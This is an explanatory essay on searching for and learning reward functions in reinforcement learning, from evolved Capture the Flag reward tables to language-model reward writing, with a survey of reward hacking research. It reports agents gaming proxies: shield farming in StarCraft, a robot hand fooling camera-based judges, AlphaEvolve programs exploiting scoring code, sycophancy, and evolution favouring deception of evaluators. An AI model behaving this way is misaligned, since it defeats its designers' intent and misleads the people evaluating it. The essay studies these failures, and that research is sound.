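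The search didn't always help. In a test where the agent drives a taxi, choosing rewards according to the situation worked well if the agent already had an accurate model of its environment, but badly if it had to learn the model at the same time. The reason may be that the agent kept changing during the search for rewards that suited it.

Bratman and colleagues also tested their method on the board game Othello, against an opponent that plans by simulating continuations of the game. Their agent learned a reward based on which squares each side occupied. At the deepest settings, learning the reward nearly doubled the time the agent spent on each move, but it still did better than ordinary agents that took the same time per move, because it could choose good moves with fewer and shorter simulations.

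## What other ways are there to search for a reward?

The searches described so far worked by trial and error. Singh and colleagues tested tens of thousands of rewards one by one, and the Capture the Flag agents altered their tables at random and copied those of winning agents. Other researchers have searched over neural networks and computer programs instead of short tables, and some calculate which way to change the reward instead of using trial and error.

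### Inheriting a sense of what is good

One of the earliest evolved rewards comes from a simulated world that Ackley and Littman described in 1991. Its creatures live on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in and carnivores to avoid. Each creature has two small neural networks. The action network chooses its moves and learns throughout its life. The evaluation network rates the creature's present situation with a single number. The creature inherits this second network, which never changes while the creature is alive. Its reward at each step is the change in the rating:

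reward = rating now − rating one step earlier

The creature learns to approach food if its inherited network gives a higher rating near food, but if the rating is higher near carnivores, it learns to approach them and probably dies before it can reproduce. Nobody has to write a fitness function, because only creatures with enough energy reproduce.

This reward looks like undiscounted potential-based shaping with the rating as the potential, so a creature that walks in a circle should gain nothing overall. But *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) describes a learning rule that uses only whether the rating rose or fell, so a loop with several small rises and one large fall would encourage more moves than it discouraged.

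Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the 1991 world because the original paper reported few of the world's settings and no statistical tests. They ran 4,000 trials with each kind of creature. A trial ended when all the creatures were dead, or after 2,000 steps.

| Creatures | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks, no learning or evolution | 905 |
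| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning and evolution together did best, as Ackley and Littman had reported, but adding evolution to learning lengthened survival by only 6 per cent. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, which suggests that 2,000 steps were too few for it to achieve much.

### Evolving a program

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) searched over short programs using genetic programming, which evolves programs by altering and recombining the better ones. Each program took some facts about the agent's situation and returned a reward. Each program was scored by the number of steps on which an agent trained with its reward was not hungry, over many layouts of the food-and-water problem.

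When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, evolution found a better reward than Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search of the same problem. That search had tested only preselected values, while the programs could also return values in between. Letting the programs also use the agent's position on the grid slowed evolution for about ten generations, then led to a slightly better reward.

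Niekum also gave the programs two or four irrelevant variables filled with random whole numbers, and progress slowed only a little. This is encouraging for larger problems, where a designer may not know which facts matter. But the result comes from one toy problem, and testing each candidate still required training agents with it.

### Calculating which way to change the reward

A gradient method estimates how a small change to the reward would alter what the agent learns, and how that would alter its performance on the true objective. It can then adjust every part of the reward at once to improve that performance.

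Write θ (theta) for the policy's parameters and η (eta) for the reward's. J_in is the return in internal reward, and J_out is the true objective, such as the probability of winning. The policy first takes a learning step on the internal reward:

θ′ = θ + α × ∂J_in/∂θ

Here α is the size of the step. The reward doesn't appear in J_out, so it can affect the true objective only through the new parameters θ′. The chain rule from calculus therefore gives

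dJ_out/dη = dJ_out/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

The first factor is how much the true objective would improve if the policy's parameters moved slightly. The second is how much a slightly different reward would have moved them. Differentiating the learning step, with the old θ held fixed, gives the second factor:

dθ′/dη = α × ∂²J_in/∂θ∂η

The method then updates the reward parameter to η′ = η + β × dJ_out/dη, where β is another step size. With many parameters, the products become matrix products, but the reasoning is the same.

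Suppose an agent has two actions. A always wins and B always loses. The policy has one parameter, and the probability of choosing A is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The internal reward is a for choosing A and b for choosing B, so

J_in = pa + (1 − p)b and J_out = p

The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the learning step is θ′ = θ + αp(1 − p)(a − b). Suppose θ starts at 0, which makes p one half, the reward is exactly wrong, with a = 0 and b = 1, and α is 1.

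- The policy's step is 0.25 × (0 − 1), so θ′ = −0.25 and the chance of choosing A falls to 0.438.
- At the new parameters, the slope of the true objective is 0.438 × 0.562 = 0.246.
- Raising a by one unit would have raised θ′ by 0.25, and raising b would have lowered it by the same amount.
- The gradient is therefore 0.246 × 0.25 = 0.062 for a and −0.062 for b.

With β = 5, a rises to 0.31 and b falls to 0.69. The table follows the same procedure for five rounds.

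| Round | Reward for A | Reward for B | Chance of A after the policy's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 48% |
| 5 | 1.21 | −0.21 | 56% |

One agent, in a single run, got worse for two rounds while its reward was still wrong, then improved. Its reward weights also changed sign, which they couldn't do in the Capture the Flag search.

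The calculation holds the old θ fixed, although earlier rewards helped produce it. It therefore includes a reward's effect on the next learning step but not its later effects.

### Gradients through planning and through a lifetime

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, describes an early gradient-based method for agents that plan. A planner turns a reward into behaviour by a fixed, differentiable calculation, so the agent can adjust the reward's parameters by gradient. It adjusts only these parameters by gradient, and does so during a single lifetime. If the planning depth is zero, the reward only scores the available actions, and the method becomes an ordinary way of training a policy.

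The test used a version of the worm-hunting grid where planning six steps ahead was enough for the best possible performance. Agents that planned fewer steps ahead improved as their rewards changed. With a separate reward for every combination of situation and action, agents at every depth approached the best possible performance. Agents that planned three to five steps ahead reached it faster with a more compact reward, based on how recently the agent had visited a place or taken an action there. Agents that planned fewer than three steps ahead never reached it with the compact reward.

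In another test, the agents planned with a map that left out the walls. They still reached near-optimal performance because the reward made up for the missing walls, but learning took more than ten times as long. Agents that planned further ahead learned more slowly because they relied more on the map.

Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, instead traced the reward's effect back through every learning step in an agent's lifetime. On the food-and-water problem, they started from a random reward and came close to the one Singh and colleagues found by exhaustive search. Their method needed more than 100 lifetimes, but it took minutes of computing time rather than hours. When an agent never ate, there was no gradient to follow, so they changed the reward at random and tried again.

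Dabney and Barto also tried using the best possible value function as a reward, but it did worse than a random one. The agent apparently found a loop of highly rated places and stayed in it instead of going to the goal.

### Learned rewards in Atari games

Many game-playing agents learn a policy directly, without planning. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the gradient approach to these agents. A neural network computes an internal reward from the current observation and action. The policy trains on the game's reward plus a small multiple of the internal reward, while the reward network trains only on the game's reward.

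A game has no formula for J_out, so the method estimates both factors of the chain rule from play. For the first factor, it uses the true return that followed each action. For the second, it uses the fact that a higher internal reward at one step would have made the actions leading up to it more likely. A strict calculation would need a new episode played with the updated policy, but to save time the method reuses the old episode and gives more weight to actions that the updated policy is more likely to take than the old one.

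The researchers compared this agent with a standard one on 15 Atari games, using five runs of 50 million steps per game. The agent with the learned reward did better on all 15, by more than 10 per cent on nine. On every game except Space Invaders and Asterix, it also beat an agent that got a constant bonus for staying alive.

These results probably flatter the method somewhat. The researchers tried six weights for the internal reward and four values of another setting, then reported the best results for each game, while the standard agent kept its default settings. They also picked games where the standard agent learned well but still had room to improve.

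Their tests on five simulated robots are fairer in this respect, because they didn't tune the settings for each robot. To make learning harder, they added up the reward and gave it to the agent only every 20 steps. The learned reward helped on four robots and hurt on the other.

They then trained the policies on the internal reward alone, as in Capture the Flag. This worked about as well as using both rewards on three of the five robots, worse on one and better on another. A learned reward can therefore carry enough information to replace the original during training, at least when the original arrives every 20 steps. A Capture the Flag result arrives after 4,500 steps, so the gradient method would have the credit assignment problem again.

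### What a reward can store

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) gave the reward network a memory of everything the agent had done in its lifetime, which lasted hundreds of episodes. Each lifetime began with a new, untrained policy and a new task, so only the reward network carried knowledge from one lifetime to the next. The policies trained on the internal reward alone.

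Tracing a gradient through thousands of policy updates was impractical. The researchers cut it off after a fixed number of updates and trained a second network to predict how much true reward the agent would collect in the rest of its life. They used four small grid worlds:

- In Empty Rooms, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in one place for 200 episodes. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, then favoured going straight back to it. Standard curiosity bonuses kept the agent exploring.
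- In Random ABC, object B was always bad, while A and C had values that changed between lifetimes. The reward led the agent to try A and C in turn, then keep going to the better one.
- In Key-Box, the agent needed a key, worth nothing in itself, to open a box. An agent trained on the true reward never opened one. With the learned reward, agents did almost as well as a hand-designed strategy.
- In the last world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward for the agent's current favourite became negative. The policy became less fixed, so the agent adapted faster when the swap came.

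A fixed table of event weights has no memory, so it could not do most of this. When the researchers removed the reward network's memory, performance fell sharply.

The learned rewards also worked for agents they had not been trained with. On Random ABC, they remained useful for agents with reversed controls, agents that could also move diagonally, and agents that used a different learning algorithm, because the rewards depended on where the agent went and not on which action took it there. Two methods that transferred a trained policy did poorly with reversed controls, although one of them had done better than the learned reward when nothing changed.

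This result is better than Booth and colleagues' study of hand-written rewards would suggest, but it covers only one change of algorithm in one small environment.

### Asking a language model to write the reward

Language models can write a reward as ordinary program code. *Eureka* (2023) introduced a simple loop in which a language model receives a description of the task and the environment's source code, then writes several candidate rewards. The system trains an agent with each candidate and scores the result with a human-supplied fitness function. It then adds the best candidate and a written account of how it did to the model's prompt, asks for new candidates, and repeats. The repetition matters because the first candidates may fail to run or may train poor agents.

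In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that each new round in Eureka builds on the best candidate from the round before, so after a bad round the search continues from a worse reward than it had already found. R2E keeps the five best rewards from all rounds. It uses separate instructions to have the language model write unusual new rewards, make cautious repairs to the best one, and combine two good ones. Each round produces 16 candidates, with more of the unusual ones early in the search.

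The tests covered 14 simulated robot tasks and no games. Every automated method used the same language model. On six of the tasks, Chang and colleagues compared the results with those from rewards written by the researchers who built the environments. In the table, 0 is the score of an agent rewarded only for success, and 1 is the score of an agent given the hand-written reward. I left the cabinet task out of the second column because it dominates the average.

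| Reward | Average of six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

RF-Agent is another recent method that uses a language model. In the cabinet task, where a robot arm has to open a drawer, agents with the hand-written reward scored 0.12, compared with 1.00 for R2E. On the other five tasks, R2E's scores ranged from barely higher than those of the hand-written rewards to about double. R2E had the highest average success rate on each of the remaining eight tasks, which involve two robot hands.

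People wrote these baseline rewards to train agents, which was not the purpose of Quake's points, so this comparison is closer to the one missing from Capture the Flag. It still doesn't show how the automated rewards would compare with those written by a person who could also test 16 candidates per round.

### Training the model that proposes rewards

In Eureka and R2E, the language model never changes and receives results from earlier trials only through its instructions. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the proposing model too. In this method, called DERL, a small language model writes formulas that combine a few ready-made signals. Each formula is used to train an agent, and the agent's score on separate validation tasks becomes the reward for the model that wrote the formula. In tests with the same computing budget,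 DERL beat both random search and fixed language models.

The agents were language models themselves. They worked in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and ScienceWorld, a similar environment with school science tasks. Both resemble text adventure games, though without opponents. The four signals were whether the agent succeeded and how well it scored on the first, middle and last thirds of its steps. The table gives success rates in per cent.

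| Reward | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new task types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Average of the four signals | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| Hand-designed (RLVMR) | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| DERL, one fixed reward | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL, reward changes in stages | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

The last two rows bear on whether changing the reward during training helps, which the Capture the Flag experiments left open. For each row, Cheng and colleagues trained a new agent after the search ended. One agent used a single reward throughout, and the other used a series of rewards in the order the search had found them. The agent trained on the series did far better on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and clearly better on new ALFWorld tasks, but there was little difference elsewhere. The two searches also differed in other ways, so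 the order of the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

DERL's gains on mathematics problems were small. Its formulas reached 60.5 and 60.9 per cent on the MATH benchmark, compared with 59.1 for rewarding only correct answers. Averaging three signals about format and layout into the correct-answer reward lowered its score to 54.9.

In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) searched for code that rewards an agent for behaving like an expert. They searched using a simplified version of Space Invaders, and the resulting code beat human-designed formulas on other simplified Atari games and on simulated robots. In *READY*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write rewards for programs that tune optimisation algorithms. None of these projects searched for a reward that helps a team beat opponents who are also learning.

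### Cost, foresight and readability

The methods differ most in how much training they observe before changing a reward.

| Method | What it searches over | What guides each change | Training observed before a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | 13 event weights | Ratings from match results | At least 1,000 matches, or about 1,400 updates |
| Niekum's genetic programming | Programs | Fitness | Whole lifetimes |
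| Zheng and colleagues, 2018 | A neural network | Gradient of the true return | One update |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2019 | A neural network with memory | Gradient, plus a prediction of later reward | A fixed number of updates |
| R2E | Program code | Score after training | A training run |
| DERL | Formulas over ready-made signals | Score after training | A full or shortened training run |

A gradient method can improve its reward within one training run. This adds some computation to each update but takes much less overall than training a new agent for every candidate reward. The saving is smaller if the method's own settings need tuning, as they did for the Atari games.

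The drawback is that a gradient covering a single update leaves out benefits that come later. In Sorg's fishing example, an agent had to give up some worms while it learned to catch fish. Such a gradient would include the loss of worms but not the later gain from fish. Predicting later reward helps, but the prediction has to be learned from lifetimes in which some agent caught fish. A search that scores agents after full training would measure the benefit directly, if one of its candidate rewards happened to encourage fishing.

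Searches of that kind need many training runs. R2E trains 16 agents per round. DERL's search for a fixed ALFWorld reward took 16 rounds, so if it had eight proposals per round, it would need 128 training runs, each making 40 passes through the data. The staged version needs less compute because it divides one normal training budget among its rounds. The whole search uses about as much compute as one full run for each proposal in a round. Like the Capture the Flag search, it carries the best agent forward, so it favours rewards that improve the agent quickly.

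Another advantage of code is that people can read it, which is partly why Chirra and colleagues chose it. A designer can look at a program and see that it rewards a robot for touching the ball. Zheng and colleagues had to plot their reward network's output along different paths through the grid to find out what it had learned.

Reading a reward is easier than predicting what an agent will do with it, though. One example formula from Cheng and colleagues subtracts a third of the agent's score on its final steps. This penalises good steps near the end, and it isn't clear from the formula why that might help. Participants in a study by Booth and colleagues often misjudged much simpler rewards.

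## Does learning the reward solve the specification problem?

Evolving the reward solves part of the problem. In Capture the Flag, it meant the researchers didn't have to decide how much each event should be worth, but they still had to define success, which is much harder outside games.

### What people still specified

Jaderberg and colleagues describe the evolved reward as "a proxy for winning". People chose everything else:

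- the 13 events that could carry a reward, and whether each was good or bad
- winning as the measure of fitness
- the program that generated the maps
- the selection rule, including who plays whom, how large a gap in skill leads to copying, and how far a weight can move at once

Fitness is an average over maps, so the map generator helps determine which agents count as good. The indoor maps are symmetrical mazes with a minimum distance between the two flags. The researchers also rotated each maze at random, because otherwise agents could have navigated by the picture of the sky. Selection would have favoured that trick because it would have won matches, so someone had to notice the possibility and decide that it wasn't the kind of skill they wanted.

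### Is success easier to state than a reward?

One objection to evolved rewards is that they only move the specification problem from the reward to the fitness measure. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to Eureka, a language-model method that needs a human-written fitness function, and notes that writing this function may be no simpler than writing the reward. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) likewise finds that automated reward design still depends on some human-made metric.

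In Capture the Flag, a fitness measure is easier to specify than a reward. A reward has to arrive often enough for an agent to learn from it, and its parts have to be balanced, or the agent will collect one at the expense of the others. Fitness only has to rank agents after they have played. The number of captures after five minutes is enough to do this, and people who disagree about the value of a pick-up can still agree on that measure.

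However, some goals are easy to state and still useless for selection. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom level and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect this, but *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that it happens too rarely for agents to learn from it alone. Evolution would have the same trouble, because it can't rank agents that all fail. Researchers therefore usually train on the game's score, but in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters. Capture the Flag largely avoids the problem of rare success because the agents play each other, so once some of them can score, there are winners and losers to compare.

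Other goals have no agreed measure. Ma and colleagues asked for agents that would win races in the driving game Gran Turismo 7 while obeying the rules and "maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model, which could also process video, compared the agents in pairs to find the best one. One of the researchers then wrote comments on that agent for the next round.

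The researchers still needed numbers to evaluate the results. They measured how long each car was in contact with other cars and how long it was off the track. They included time off the track because some agents had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. An agent passed if neither number was worse than the worst value among five agents trained on an expert-written reward. All ten runs of the system with human comments produced an agent that passed, but only three did when a language model wrote the comments.

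People can get good results without writing a fitness function. Three of the ten runs with human comments produced agents that finished higher on average than those with the expert-written reward. But someone still had to supply the judgement, and the meaning of "good sportsmanship" depended partly on that person. Ten people who knew the game agreed with one another on 79 per cent of the pairs they compared, and the model agreed with them on 74 per cent.

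### The measure decides what evolves

Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, ran the same search with three different fitness measures. They used Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth and score by getting it past the other's paddle. They divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's paddle. Each reward signal assigned 0 or 1 to each region the ball could be in, so there were eight possible signals. The signal 110, for example, rewards the agent when the ball is behind the opponent's paddle or between the paddles.

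The three goals were to win points, lose points, and cooperate by keeping the ball in play. The search started with three of the eight signals and trained an agent on each. After every further million steps, it dropped the worst signal for each goal and added new ones, until it had tried all eight and had one left per goal. The table shows how agents with the three remaining signals performed in a 100,000-step test after eight million steps of training.

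| Goal | Signal kept | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 100 | 494 | 499 | 100 |
| Losing | 000 | 0 | 1,382 | 72 |
| Cooperating | 110 | 194 | 200 | 253 |
| (Random play) | none | 58 | 999 | 94 |

When the goal was to lose at Pong, the search selected the signal that gives no rewards. An agent trained without rewards learns nothing useful, so it loses. It lost even more points than an agent moving at random, probably because random movement sometimes hits the ball. An agent trained with signal 101, which rewards losing a point, lost 1,380 points, so the choice between the two signals was close to chance. Fitness depends only on how the agent plays, so a reward that teaches it to lose can score about the same as one that teaches it nothing.

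The signal kept for cooperating is also a little surprising, because it rewards scoring as well as keeping the ball in play. Most people would probably have chosen 010. The two signals did almost equally well on average over all of training, and a million steps later 010 was slightly ahead.

In Pong, each fitness measure at least matched what the researchers wanted. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* describes two games where a natural choice of measure undermines the researchers' goal. In both games, five agents collect apples, and the researchers want the group to collect as many as possible. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean the water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents destroy the crop if they quickly pick everything.

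Each agent received a reward for its own apples plus an internal reward, which a small network computed from how well all five agents had been doing. In one version, each agent had its own reward network, which evolution selected by that agent's return. In another, all five agents in a match shared one reward network, which evolution selected by the group's total return. The part of each agent that chose actions still evolved according to individual return.

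| Reward network | Group's return in Cleanup | Group's return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 |
| One per agent, selected by individual return | No better than 0 | Moderately above 400 |
| Shared, selected by group return | As high as with a hand-designed reward | As high as with a hand-designed reward |

Individual selection fails in Cleanup because an agent whose reward makes it clean the water provides apples for four others that stay in the orchard. Those four collect more apples than the cleaner, so evolution removes the cleaner's reward network.

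The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fitness measure, because the agents in the last row also shared a network. In another version, the researchers kept individual selection but had cooperative agents play with other cooperative agents. This worked as well as group selection, so how agents are matched can matter as much as the fitness measure. Capture the Flag already had a group measure, because an agent's rating depended on whether its team won.

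### How selection corrects a bad proxy

Even with the right fitness measure, some reward tables in a population will encourage the wrong behaviour. Evolution can remove such a table once its agents start losing, whereas a fixed reward stays the same even if its agents keep losing.

In this invented example, Capture the Flag agents settle into one of two styles. Hunters chase opponents and ignore the flags, while runners go for the flag and tag only opponents who get in their way. The next table shows what each player does in a typical match between two hunters and two runners, and how much reward each player gets at different weights for tagging, with the other Quake points unchanged.

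| Per player | Hunter | Runner |
|---|---|---|
| Tags of opponents without the flag | 20 | 3 |
| Pick-ups | 0 | 2 |
| Captures by the player | 0 | 1 |
| Captures by the teammate | 0 | 1 |
| Reward with Quake points (a tag is worth 1) | 20 | 16 |
| Reward if a tag is worth 0.8 | 16 | 15.4 |
| Reward if a tag is worth 0.64 | 12.8 | 14.9 |
| Match result | Loses 0–2 | Wins 2–0 |

With Quake points, an agent earns more by hunting than by running the flag, but hunting loses the match. Discounting would make this worse because captures take time. Population-based training with fixed Quake points might still replace a hunter's network with a runner's, because it selects networks by match results. But the copy would keep training on Quake points, which would push it back towards hunting.

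If the table can evolve, two decreases of 20 per cent lower the weight for a tag to 0.64, and running becomes the better way to earn reward. Suppose an agent with this table learns to run, and a team of two such agents would beat two hunters 75 per cent of the time. Hunters will then copy the runner's table along with its network, and the reward that made them hunt will start to disappear from the population.

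Something like hunting has happened in practice. Dharna and colleagues describe StarCraft II battles in which agents earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some units had shields that grew back, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. People had to fix this by hand. Selecting for battles won could have weakened that reward automatically if the habit made the agents lose battles.

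### Where the correction runs out

The hunters also show why greedy selection can miss an improvement. After one decrease, a tag is worth 0.8 and hunting still earns slightly more, 16 against 15.4. The agent therefore keeps hunting, gains no advantage from the new table, and has to survive by luck until a second decrease.

The correction also depends on comparing agents with one another. If all 30 agents are hunters, nobody captures a flag, every match is a draw, and no table has an advantage. The correction is slow, too, because an agent spends at least 1,000 matches learning from each table, good or bad.

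A reward can also score well by luck, because scores are noisy. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, measured this in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward had twelve numbers that set how much an agent was rewarded for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. A candidate's fitness was the agent's average success rate during training on two tasks, with three runs on each.

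The three best rewards from an evolutionary search scored 0.71, 0.69 and 0.68. When Metoyer repeated the training ten times per task, they scored only 0.59, 0.60 and 0.50. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates, which would explain the drop. But the three best rewards from a random search scored higher when retested, so luck may not fully explain it.

Metoyer then froze the evolved reward that had done best in the retest and trained new agents with it. On a task not used in the search, their average success rate was 0.46, compared with 0.004 for agents rewarded only for completing the task. Agents trained with a hand-designed reward that singled out the relevant key and locked door averaged 0.77.

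In this kind of reward, each event satisfies a "need", and the agent earns reward as its needs fall. In the last test, Metoyer added a shortcut, an action that set all the needs to zero at once without the agent having to pick up or open anything. On one of the original tasks, the average success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 of agents with no extra reward, while the internal reward collected per attempt rose from 0.59 to 0.64.

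The search could not have selected against this weakness because the shortcut didn't exist during the search. Metoyer recommends adding any exploits one can anticipate to the search environments. This is sensible, but anticipating exploits is one of the hardest parts of writing a reward by hand. The test covers only one reward and one task, so it doesn't show how often searched rewards fail this way.

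In Capture the Flag, too, selection stops correcting agents when training ends. An agent that later loses every match on a new kind of map keeps the same network. Selection also can no longer correct goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues a different goal from the one it was trained to pursue when conditions change.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

It would be better to have a proxy that doesn't need correcting. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

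J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is the expected return. If no such pair exists, improving the agent's proxy return can never make its true return worse.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two, while the owner prefers the reverse, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner.

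This safety depends on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the same proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic nine times out of ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and small changes to a policy can shift these frequencies in every direction. Each return rises fastest in one direction, and unless the two directions are the same, some small change raises one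 return and lowers the other.

However, Skalse and colleagues showed that if the agent has only a finite list of policies, as the robot did at first, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward without treating all policies as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding an exception for cases where the policies' frequencies all lie on a single line. Any reward that distinguishes between such policies can only rank them in one order or its reverse.

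By this standard, the evolved Capture the Flag reward tables are almost certainly hackable, since an agent can earn reward for picking up the flag in a match it loses. But the definition is very strict, because it counts conflicts between policies that training may never produce. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of hackability meant to fit realistic cases better. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy must be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is closer to the selection test in Capture the Flag, where a reward table spreads if agents trained on it beat the current ones.

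### Learning the reward from people

Selection by outcome needs an outcome that a computer can score. When there isn't one, researchers can try to infer what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with a reward that a person has written and treats it as evidence about the true goal. The method deals with the limits of designers, who write the wrong reward by mistake, whereas Singh and colleagues had studied the limits of agents.

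The method assumes that designers test their rewards and tend to choose ones that work well in training:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the value, measured by the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written reward.

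In the main example, a designer trains a robot on maps of dirt and grass, and rewards it for reaching a target while keeping off the grass. The robot then has to cross a map where 5 per cent of the squares are lava. If it optimises this reward as written, it may drive straight through the lava, which the designer never thought to penalise. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so a robot using inverse reward design treats that value as unknown and plans for the worst plausible case, which takes it around the lava.

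An agent with an evolved table has no such caution and treats every weight as exact, even one that has drifted by chance. But caution has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid a pot of gold. The method also requires computing what behaviour each possible reward would produce, which is slow in a complex environment. And it can't be expected to work well unless those possible rewards include something close to the true one.

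Another approach learns the reward from human judgments, so no one has to write it. People compare pairs of examples of an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the model's predictions. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained this way to grasp an object. The judges saw the hand from only one angle, so it learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

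Language models trained on human preferences have similar problems. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists needlessly long answers and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). *Correlated Proxies* adds that rewards learned from people often fail on behaviour unlike their training examples, which is a problem because an improving agent keeps producing new behaviour. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking the policy itself before relying on it.

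Evolution doesn't avoid the problem if people judge fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models fitness as the sum of real usefulness and success at misleading the evaluator, and concludes that evolution will increase both. Objective criteria would remove the pressure to deceive people, though other kinds of reward hacking would remain. The result of a Capture the Flag match is one such criterion, since an agent gains nothing by merely appearing to have captured a flag.

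### Searches that exploit their own fitness measure

The remaining risk with an objective measure is a loophole in how the computer scores it. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it for mathematics, reports that programs often exploit the scoring function. One user found that the system had invented a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. An automated critic caught many loopholes before the search began, but new ones still often appeared during the search.

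A search can then spread the exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can become the parent of many later ones, just as a winning agent's reward table spreads through a population. To prevent this, a separate AI agent reads each program and excludes any that seem to cheat. Making the search faster wouldn't help. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) points out that with the wrong target, faster adaptation may raise the score without bringing the behaviour closer to what the designers intended.

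These systems search for programs, which can sometimes interfere with the scoring directly. A reward table can affect a match result only through the way an agent plays, so searching for rewards leaves fewer ways to cheat. The search can still favour a reward that leads agents to exploit the rules. For example, if Ma and colleagues had judged their Gran Turismo agents only by finishing position, a reward that encouraged illegal shortcuts could have looked like an improvement.

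## What does an agent trained on a learned reward come to pursue?

Once training ends, an FTW agent is a fixed network that turns images into actions. One could describe it as playing to win, playing for its internal reward, or just heading for flags. All three descriptions fit an ordinary match about equally well, but they predict different behaviour when conditions change.

Here, an agent "pursues" something only in the sense that its behaviour keeps leading to it in varied circumstances. The table gives invented situations in which the three descriptions would imply different behaviour, assuming the agent knows what is going on.

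| Situation | Pursues winning | Pursues internal reward | Pursues things that look like flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary match | Captures flags | Captures flags | Captures flags |
| One capture ahead with ten seconds left, while an opponent runs off with the home flag | Chases the opponent | Grabs the opposing flag, if its table values that more | Grabs the opposing flag |
| A switch gives the reward for a capture without scoring | Ignores the switch | Presses it repeatedly | Ignores the switch |
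| A picture of a flag hangs on a wall | Ignores the picture | Ignores the picture | Runs to the picture |

Good training scores don't show which of the three kinds an agent is. If agents of different kinds choose the same actions in every training match, they collect the same reward, win equally often and get the same updates. Testing on new maps is of limited help. Jaderberg and colleagues found that their agents could play in teams of sizes they had not trained in, but an agent of any of the three kinds could do that.

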